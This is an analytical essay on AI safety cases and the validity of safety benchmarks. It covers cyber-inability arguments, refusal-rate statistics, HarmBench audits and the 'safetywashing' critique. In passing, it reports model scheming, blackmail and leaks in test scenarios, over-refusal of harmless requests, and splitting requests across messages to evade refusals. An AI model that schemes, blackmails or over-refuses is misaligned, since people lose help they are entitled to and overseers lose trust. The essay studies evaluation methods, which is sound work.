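*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses Claims-Arguments-Evidence to show how a developer could argue that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This is an inability argument, so it has to hold even without safeguards. The template contains no results from a real model, but it is useful because it makes explicit the reasoning developers already rely on when they publish test scores.

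The argument starts with a risk model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI model counts as a concern if it would raise the analyst to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

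Since nobody can test this on a real power grid, the developer uses capture-the-flag challenges as proxy tasks. In each challenge, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can discover weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The developer then sets a threshold based on how well apprentices do without the model's help.

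Next, the developer chooses the test settings. The model may work alone as an agent, work with occasional help from a tester, or advise a person who does the task. Finally, the developer runs the tests. The argument can succeed only if the model does not score above the apprentice's level.

Every stage of this argument depends on a bridging premise.

| Stage | Bridging premise | Support offered |
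|---|---|---|
| All risks to cyber risk | The list of risk areas is complete, and the risks are acceptable when added together | Outside assessments and standard hazard analyses |
| Cyber risk to two kinds of attack | Every relevant attack is either conventional or novel | None (an assumption) |
| Conventional attacks to risk models | The chosen risk models include the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Published risk research and outside validation |
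| Risk model to proxy tasks | A model that stays below the threshold could not give the attacker the help described | Experiments with people and expert judgement, plus an assumption that only the tasks and thresholds matter |
| Proxy tasks to test settings | The settings cover the ways in which attackers would use the model | Expert input |
| Test settings to result | The testers drew out as much ability as the risk model requires | Records of their efforts, further training on the tasks and independent review, plus an assumption that they considered every key reason for a misleadingly low score |

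Goemans and colleagues leave three assumptions unsupported. One is that every attack is either conventional or novel. They consider this a logical truth, but their definitions don't quite guarantee it. They define a conventional attack as one that uses well-understood techniques that have already been observed, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities to attack in an unknown way. An attack that uses a technique criminals already use but nobody understands well fits neither definition. Better definitions could close this small gap, but they can't settle the other two assumptions, which are about the world.

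The template also lists defeaters, for example that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, or that foreign governments may have better training data than the testers. Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely eight of these defeaters were to hold, using a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini with different job titles. The panel put seven of the eight between 62% and 73%. The defeaters are plausible even without these figures, which deserve little weight because copies of one small model don't provide independent opinions.

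### Why failing a test can be more informative than passing one

The template's reasoning from a low score runs as follows.

1. The non-expert can do serious damage with the model's help only if the model has a certain level of hacking ability.
2. Any model with that ability would score above the threshold on the proxy tasks.
3. This model scored below the threshold.
4. Therefore, the model lacks the ability, and the non-expert cannot do serious damage with its help.

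This argument is valid. It works best when the proxy tasks are easier than the real attack, because a model that fails the easier tasks should also fail the harder one. Goemans and colleagues apply the same idea to choosing risk models. They tell developers to examine at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities, because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

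Now compare the argument from a refusal score.

1. A safe chatbot would refuse at least 99% of the requests in the benchmark.
2. This chatbot refused 99% of them.
3. Therefore, this chatbot is safe.

Concluding that a chatbot is safe because it reached a score that all safe chatbots reach is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since unsafe chatbots can reach that score too. The premise that all safe chatbots reach it is also doubtful, because a chatbot that knows too little to help anyone do harm could be safe without refusing anything. If that premise is true, a low score would prove the chatbot unsafe, but no score could prove it safe by itself.

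Ruling out harm also has weaknesses, mostly in line 2. A capable model may score badly because the testers gave it poor prompts or the wrong tools. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the dangerous ability, and that every model without it would fail the test. If elicitation is good enough that only 5% of capable models would fail, a failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If poor elicitation lets 40% of capable models fail, the probability falls only to about 29%.

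A task that is easier for people may not be easier for an AI model. Someone who can attack a power grid can presumably solve a beginner's puzzle, but a model with a different mix of strengths could fail the puzzle and still help with the attack. The developer therefore needs evidence that the tasks predict real ability in models as well as in humans. Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure.

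Line 1 can also fail because, under the template, help counts as dangerous only if it raises an attacker to a higher skill level. A model that let thousands of non-experts attack ten times as often, without making them more skilled, would not cross that threshold. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs to account for larger and more frequent attacks.

Also, developers can make an inability argument only while their models keep failing the tests. Once a model passes, its developer has to argue something else, for example that its safeguards will prevent misuse. Refusal scores then become central to the safety case, and the developer can no longer use the valid form of inference above.

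### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, the York researchers who criticised AI safety cases for starting too late, also object to how this template uses evidence. They single out its claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The template attaches evidence directly to this claim, without an argument explaining how the evidence supports it.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence lets an author attach evidence directly to a claim, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* limits this to claims that the evidence directly demonstrates. Any further inference belongs in the argument. The evidence here is adequate monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. All of it concerns what the developer will do once a new risk or attack has appeared. Even excellent plans would support only the claim that harm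 from a novel attack would be limited, which is much narrower than the claim that there is no risk. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that the harm might happen faster than the developer could respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down.

Barrett and colleagues show what the missing argument might look like. In their hypothetical version, the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days, and no past novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of loss in the seven days after its detection. They then use a substitution to claim that an attack using AI would not exceed that loss either. The side-claim must justify the assumption that attacks with AI would resemble past attacks in this respect, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that. The researchers do not present the argument as strong, and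 they point out that it considers only financial harm. But a reviewer can see its flaws much more easily than when the claim rested on three pieces of evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby's figures for aircraft help explain the York researchers' earlier complaint about relying on tests of a finished model. Failures that would bring down an airliner must happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* without failure is only about 50%. Demonstrating the required rate by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

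Regulators can accept far less testing because they have other reasons to trust the design. If engineers are already 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. AI developers seldom have such reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that finding them afterwards may be infeasible for systems built with machine learning, which "lack the structure and design" that could provide them.

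This warning supports the York diagnosis but makes the remedy look harder. Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider hazards from the start, for instance by changing the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons, and to record which risks remain and who accepted them. Evidence from these earlier stages would help because it differs in kind from test scores. Bloomfield and Rushby express the value of a second piece of evidence, *E*₂, to someone who already has *E*₁ as

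*P*(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / *P*(*C* | *E*₁) = *P*(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

New evidence supports claim C most when it would be surprising given the old evidence alone, but expected if C is also true. Further refusal scores add little because the first score already makes them likely. Evidence that the model never learned how to make a poison could add more.

Earlier evidence still needs side-claims. One of the York paper's examples of reducing risk is a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to cut scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals) from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages come from tests, so a developer would have to explain why they should hold after release.

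### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

A more basic objection is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons to believe it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls Nancy Leveson probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, and lists this tendency, known as confirmation bias, first among her objections. Leveson's papers on the subject include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). The bias may also spread to the people who are supposed to check the argument. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae and Peter Ladkin (2014) discuss her suggestion that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging it.

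*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

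Confirmation bias matters particularly for side-claims. A developer who believes the chatbot is safe will probably find it obvious that the benchmark resembles real use, and so may not think to write this down. The bias can also affect the choice of test. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer who tests hacking ability on tasks that are less likely to reveal it.

Not all assurance engineers accept that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. Ladkin asked why assessors in civil aviation, which has no comparable safety-case regime, don't suffer badly from the same bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a thread on the same mailing list, a practitioner reports that companies present the same cases for the same equipment under both systems, and sees no sign of systematic bias. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements, and they would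 find it hard to notice a bias they all shared.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede that confirmation bias is a credible risk that deserves consideration, but they reject some other criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. Habli is also one of the York critics, who complain that AI developers do almost exactly that. The two positions are consistent, but they imply that a defence of safety cases in older industries may not apply to those written for AI.

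The most practical response is to assign someone to prove the developer wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not establish its conclusion. This team's task is easier because it needs only one strong defeater, while the developer has to answer them all. Barrett and colleagues compare the arrangement to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely cancel out. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch by accident. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

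The comparison with a trial assumes that both sides can examine the evidence and that a neutral judge decides. But an outside reviewer of an AI model may see only what the developer chooses to share, and the developer usually decides whether to release the model. The two sides' biases may therefore not cancel out. A counter-case by the developer's own staff would be weaker still if they expected to be penalized for delaying a product.

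## What a benchmark score can and cannot support

The lowest claim in the chatbot's argument was that it refused 990 of the 1,000 requests in the benchmark. Most people read such a score more broadly, as a measure of how strongly a model tends to refuse harmful requests or how safe it is, and they compare models on that basis. Whether a score supports such a reading is a question of construct validity. Psychologists have argued for decades about how to answer it, because they also use tests to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

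### Two accounts of validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. A refusal benchmark measures models' tendency to refuse harmful requests only if models have such a tendency and differences in that tendency cause the differences in their scores. Correlation isn't enough, because a developer's headcount might predict its models' refusal scores quite well without measuring their tendency to refuse.

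Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that people should validate how they interpret and use a score, rather than the test itself. Anyone who proposes a new interpretation or use must argue for it and defend the argument's assumptions. A refusal score might be a good way to check that an update hasn't weakened a chatbot's refusals, but a poor way to decide whether to release the chatbot at all. An argument for the first use would not justify the second.

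Borsboom and Kane disagree about what the word "valid" applies to, but a developer has to satisfy both accounts. A thermometer can measure temperature accurately without showing that a patient is well enough to go home. Borsboom would call the thermometer valid and say the doctor needs other reasons for her decision, while Kane would treat sending the patient home as a use of the reading that needs its own argument. Similarly, a developer who cites a refusal benchmark has to show that it measures refusal, or find a better benchmark, and then explain what refusal has to do with harm.

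*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses Toulmin's terms to divide the reasoning behind a score into data, claim and warrant. The data are a table of which models passed which items. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant is that a single attribute, the tendency to refuse, drives the responses. The warrant is also a bridging premise, and the developer needs it before any of the premises about harm. If several attributes drive the responses, the score blends them, and a higher score need not mean more consistent refusal.

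### What zero failures in 1,000 prompts can show

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the developer improves its chatbot, then draws 1,000 prompts at random from the harmful requests it expects people to send, and the chatbot refuses them all. Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot fails on a prompt drawn in this way. If the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is

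(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 1%, a clean test would be extremely unlikely, with a probability of about 0.004%. If it were 0.1%, more than a third of such tests would be clean. To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the failure rate at which a clean test has a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The bound is therefore about 0.3% per prompt. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure. Statisticians approximate this bound with the "rule of three", which puts it at roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

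Now assume, as before, that the public sends 100,000 harmful requests a day:

100,000 × 0.003 = 300

A perfect score on 1,000 prompts is thus compatible with as many as 300 harmful answers a day, or about 110,000 a year. The true number may be much lower, and could even be zero, but the developer would need more evidence to show this. To lower the bound to one harmful answer a day, the developer would have to run about 300,000 prompts without a failure. The original chatbot, which failed ten times in 1,000, has an upper bound of about 1.7%, or 1,700 harmful answers a day.

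The perfect score also leaves the risk of catastrophic harm largely unknown. With 100 serious requests a year, the earlier formula *N* × *a* × *u* still allows a yearly probability of a mass killing of up to 0.3 × *u*, where *u* is the chance that an answer leads to one. The developer has not yet measured *u*.

These figures assume that the 1,000 prompts are independent tests. Suppose they are really 100 ideas in ten wordings each, and the chatbot treats all ten wordings of an idea alike. The developer has then in effect run only 100 trials, so the bound rises to about 3%, or up to 3,000 harmful answers a day.

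The bound also fails if real requests differ from the ones the developer drew. Say that 95% of the public's harmful requests resemble the developer's prompts, while the other 5% come from people who use methods absent from the test, such as spreading a request over several messages. Let *q* be the failure rate for those people. The overall failure rate is then

0.95*p* + 0.05*q*

The test puts an upper limit on *p* but provides no information about *q*. If *q* is 20%, these people alone receive 1,000 harmful answers a day, more than three times the supposed maximum. Running a million more prompts of the original kind would reduce the uncertainty about *p* but would not change this number. The developer could instead test every kind of request and weight the results by how common each kind is, but that requires data on real use.

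### An audit of HarmBench

The calculation also treats all failures as the same kind. Stewart and colleagues tested whether this is reasonable, using data from HELM Safety, a Stanford University suite that combines five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five contain harmful prompts and could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse them.

On three of those four, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every item. Such benchmarks are saturated, meaning they no longer separate the models being compared. Saturation is also common outside safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. A saturated benchmark may still expose an unusually weak model, but a developer that reports 94% on one has shown only that its model performs about as well on it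 as most others.

The remaining benchmark was HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67. Stewart and colleagues analysed the responses of 81 models to 398 of its 400 items. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests ("standard" items), 99 place a harmful request in a longer scenario ("contextual"), and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two language models had graded every response on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a response as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

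A raw count of passes cannot distinguish a difficult item from an item that measures something else. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version, the probability that a model passes an item is

*P*(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, meaning its tendency to refuse, and *b* is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. *k* is how sharply the item separates models above that level from models below it. If one attribute drives all the responses, a single *θ* for each model should predict them well. If several do, giving each model a separate *θ* for each attribute should improve the predictions.

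The researchers fitted both kinds of statistical model to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*P*), where *P* is the probability the model gave the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% would score 0.693. The best model with one dimension scored 0.322. A model with separate dimensions for standard, contextual and copyright items scored 0.258 and did better in all five splits. Roughly, it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of 77%, compared with 72% for the one-dimensional model.

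A single score can hide large differences when a benchmark's items measure different things. Suppose two chatbots each pass 268 of the 398 items, a score of 67%. The first reproduces copyrighted text on all 100 copyright items but fails only 30 of the 298 standard and contextual items. The second never reproduces copyrighted text but fails 130 of those 298 items.

Copyright items cause much of the problem. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with judging a request harmful. Ability on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, while ability on copyright items correlated with the other two at only 0.603 and 0.451. When the researchers removed the copyright items, treating standard and contextual items separately still improved predictions in every split,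 but only from 0.293 to 0.278. They say this doesn't establish that the two types measure distinct attributes. A developer could therefore fairly reply that HarmBench without its copyright items comes close to measuring one thing. The audit is a much stronger objection to the score people usually quote, which includes the copyright items.

The researchers also checked whether it mattered which company had built a model. If the tendency to refuse is all that matters, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with equal tendencies should be equally likely to pass any item. They sorted the models into three bands of ability and compared the two companies' pass rates on each item within each band. Among hundreds of items, some will differ by chance, so they simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the company made no difference. They flagged an item only if its actual gap exceeded the largest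 gap in 95% of the simulations.

Matching models on a single ability score flagged 13 items, while matching them on separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright items flagged one. A second statistical method flagged 17 items with the single score and two with the separate scores.

The 13 flags don't show that either company's models are safer. A likely explanation is that models with the same total refused different kinds of request, like the two imaginary chatbots. But the researchers can't rule out real differences between the companies. They calculated the separate scores from the same items they were testing, so those scores may already include some of the differences. A few cybercrime items still showed differences when they grouped the items by topic.

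Stewart and colleagues list further limits. Their 81 models are a convenience sample, with only 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from one company share training methods, so their scores are not independent. The grades come from two language models that have biases, and HarmBench's original scoring method might produce a different pattern. The audit shows that one dimension is too few but does not establish how many there are. It also covers only one release of one suite, and the newest models in it date from late 2025.

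A more general objection to this kind of audit is that a score can be useful without measuring a single attribute. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs that need not be correlated. A safety score could work the same way, and rejecting it for failing Borsboom's conditions would then be a mistake.

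Anyone who defends a benchmark score as a sum has to justify the weight it gives each kind of harm. HarmBench contains 100 items about copyright and 56 about chemical or biological harm, so the average gives copyright nearly twice the weight. A regulator deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release would probably not choose those weights.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

If an attribute is real, different tests of it should rank models in a similar order. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Tests of unrelated attributes should give less similar rankings, a property called discriminant validity. Desai and colleagues adapted both ideas to 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety and 17 about capability, and ran 53 models on them.

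They first dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four were saturated, and scores on the other four depended heavily on whether models answered in the expected format. In one of those four, the instructions required a single-word answer, although 52 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

Among the 48 that remained, capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed with one another, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were frequently close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore make its model look better or worse than a competitor's by choosing a different refusal benchmark. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "refusal" may cover several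 kinds of behaviour.

The scoring format explains some of the disagreement between benchmarks. In a regression, sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the researchers sorted formats into just two groups, benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal benchmarks with free answers, perhaps because picking the safe option from a list is a different task from turning down a request.

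Some benchmarks seem to have the wrong label. BBQ, a test of social bias, has questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased against women, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They add that developers often report this accuracy as their only measure of bias.

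The evidence is more favourable to refusal benchmarks with free-form answers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. The models' estimated abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so models seem to have a stable tendency that both benchmarks measure. The study used 296 HarmBench items, which suggests that it left out the copyright ones. If so, the result fits well with the audit by Stewart and colleagues.

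But this tendency may not be the one developers want to measure. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the tendency "refusal strictness". The name fits because a model can raise its score on a refusal benchmark by refusing more of everything, and would score 100% if it refused every message.

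Labels were unreliable here too. Do-Not-Answer is also a set of harmful requests, yet its results grouped with those of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Their shared factor was almost unrelated to strictness (correlation 0.01). The researchers caution that their factor names summarize a statistical pattern, and that they couldn't clearly decide between two factors and three. They also say that using a benchmark score to support an important safety claim requires evidence that the score predicts what it is supposed to.

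In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied Kane's idea to one use of a score, choosing the safest model to run as an agent. They compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, where models judge records of other agents' actions, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

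R-Judge's headline metric has a fault of its own. The metric, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction *r* of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If a developer cited an F1 of 0.69 as evidence of good judgement, its model would have scored no better than this program.

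In one of the comparisons, the two tests did agree. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreak resistance, though the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports reading AgentHarm as a measure of that compliance, but not as a measure of safety in general.

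### Safety scores and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) raised the worry that many safety benchmarks mainly measure how capable a model is. The researchers gave each of several dozen models a capability score, using the single dimension that best summarised the models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Some correlated as closely as the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, do with each other (about 0.82, according to the paper). A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

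Those results are from 2024 and concern models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. Later studies found a less uniform pattern. One of them, *PropensityBench* (2025), measures how readily models take unsafe actions when working as agents. In the table below, a positive correlation means more capable models scored as safer. The studies measured capability in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

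| Study | Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Knowledge of everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Ren and colleagues | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Ren and colleagues | Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| *PropensityBench* | Low propensity for unsafe actions | 0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | Judging both safe and unsafe records correctly (R-Judge) | 0.71 |
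| Wang and colleagues | Recognising harmless records as harmless (R-Judge) | 0.16 |
| Wang and colleagues | Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 |

Scores on tests of what a model knows or can work out tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of what it is inclined to do mostly don't. Ren and colleagues suggested this distinction but warned against relying on it without measuring. The two R-Judge rows show why, since they use the same records and the same models' verdicts and differ only in how the researchers calculated the score. Desai and colleagues also got mixed results. More capable models did better on ethics benchmarks but worse on privacy and on a group of tests for unsafe behaviour. That group includes WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, which rates models as safer when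 they know less.

The correlations can also change a great deal with the choice of models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between recognising harmless records and general knowledge when they had run nine models, but only 0.16 with 20. The correlation for blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when they added newer models. With so few models, either change could be partly chance. A correlation from 2024 may not hold for the models that companies release today.

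A safety score that closely follows capability may still be relevant to whether a product is safe. The charge of safetywashing is about research, where a company that has merely trained a larger model shouldn't call the result a breakthrough in safety. A claim about deployment safety doesn't require safety and capability to be separate. If a more capable chatbot gives fewer wrong drug doses, the people who ask it about medicines are safer, whatever the reason for the improvement.

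Greater capability can also increase other risks. A model that knows more chemistry will probably make fewer mistakes about medicines, but it may also give more useful help to someone who wants to make a poison. That help would raise *u* in the formula for catastrophic harm. A developer that offers a high truthfulness score as evidence of safety therefore has to consider whether the training that raised the score also made misuse more dangerous.

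A benchmark's low correlation with capability proves little by itself. Scores assigned by coin toss would have no systematic relationship with capability or anything else. To show that a benchmark bears on harm, researchers would have to compare models' scores with what happens when people use those models. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing benchmark scores with success at customer-service tasks, conduct in fictional scenarios and resistance to jailbreaks. But these are also tests, and they say that none of them estimates harm in deployment.

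## Surveys of safety cases, benchmarks and company reports

Close study of a few benchmarks shows that a score can mean less than its label suggests, but finding out how often people conclude more than such evidence supports requires reading many documents and counting. Several groups have surveyed industrial safety cases, AI benchmarks and AI companies' reports in this way. Most of them counted something other than mismatches between evidence and conclusion, such as whether a benchmark defines its terms or whether outsiders can check a claim.

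### Fallacies in three industrial safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, came closest to counting the mismatch itself. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and picked three that non-specialists could follow. The first was a case by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL for letting aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was a case that a clay formation in Switzerland was stable enough to store radioactive waste for ten million years. The third was a EUROCONTROL study of whether a single safety case could cover all its members' airspace.

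Two of the researchers separately read each document, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, and named the faults using Damer's textbook. They then agreed on a final list. It had two fallacies from the 22 pages on the clay, 14 from two pages of diagrams in the airspace study, and 29 from the nine pages of diagrams on vertical separation.

| Fallacy in the vertical-separation case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
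|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fallacious use of language | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Omission of key evidence | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Much of the evidence in this safety case did not support the claim directly above it. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. It rested on four premises. Three of them stated only that various parts of the airlines' training programme were specified on paper, but a fully specified programme can still teach crews the wrong things. Greenwell and colleagues judged that only the fourth premise had anything to do with validity.

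The total of 29 fallacies includes one inference counted 15 times. The safety case used this inference repeatedly, and it accounts for 15 of the 16 "wrong reasons". Reviewer A marked it a few times and then ignored it, while reviewer B marked it every time. If we count it once, the total falls to 15. Only four of the 29 fallacies were marked by both reviewers. Each reviewer also found two ambiguous passages, but not the same two.

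The study directly recorded three instances of *ignoratio elenchi*, under Damer's name for it, "drawing the wrong conclusion". All three were in one document, and the reviewer with more training in logic found them all. The researchers then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers to look out for, but left this one out. They put it in a group that two of them had judged unlikely to appear in safety arguments "for various reasons". They explain why some fallacies are in that group, for instance that hardly anyone would write down wishful thinking, but they don't explain why this one is, although they had just found three examples.

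An engineer using the list could still catch the fault under another name, such as "irrelevant premise", "oversimplification" or "fallacious composition". Oversimplification means citing evidence from a model of a system without showing that the model matches the system. Both reviewers found fallacious composition twice in the airspace study, which argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when controllers hand an aircraft from one region to the next.

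Greenwell and colleagues examined only the form of the arguments, so their counts don't imply that the aircraft or the waste store were unsafe. Their three documents were chosen for being readable and can't give a rate for safety cases in general. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), a later survey of six safety arguments from ten papers, can't give one either. It included only papers that already discussed defeaters, so, as expected, the arguments had some.

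### Reviews of benchmarks

In AI, reviews have mostly covered benchmarks rather than safety cases. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks, and several of its counts correspond to ways the chatbot's refusal score differed from a claim about deployment.

| Respect | Count among 210 safety benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Property | 79 base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard |
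| Users and inputs | 186 use a fixed set of data, and 143 use single exchanges instead of conversations |
| Severity of harm | 166 rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates; 36 distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels |
| Kinds of risk | 170 test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance |
| Stated limits | 72 specify which risks they cover |

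Yu and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a system is safe to deploy. The counts support that conclusion about a benchmark score offered by itself, but they describe how people build benchmarks, not what developers infer from them. A benchmark of single exchanges is a reasonable way to study single exchanges, and the error occurs only if a developer cites the result as though it covered long conversations.

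The percentages are also less precise than they look. The researchers read benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, at about 160, then continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good for finding which problems exist, but it isn't designed to estimate how common each one is. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result. The researchers describe the counts as indicating trends.

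*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a separate survey, found much the same neglect of severity. Only two of the 40 benchmarks it covers explicitly weight harms by how serious they are. It also reports that nobody has validated the benchmarks' results against records of real incidents, so it is still unknown whether high scores are associated with fewer accidents.

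Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) conducted a broader survey in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, and used a small language model to discard the clearly unsuitable ones. Twenty-nine experts then read the rest and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 8% of these were about alignment (whether models behave as people intend), so the results mostly concern tests of ability.

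Of the 445 benchmarks, 78% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half the papers (53%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and the reviewers were fairly generous about what counted. An author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could be enough. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so most readers could not tell a real difference from noise.

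Two experts read the same paper in only 46 cases. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. That much disagreement would not change the broad picture, but a difference of a few percentage points between two of the counts would mean little.

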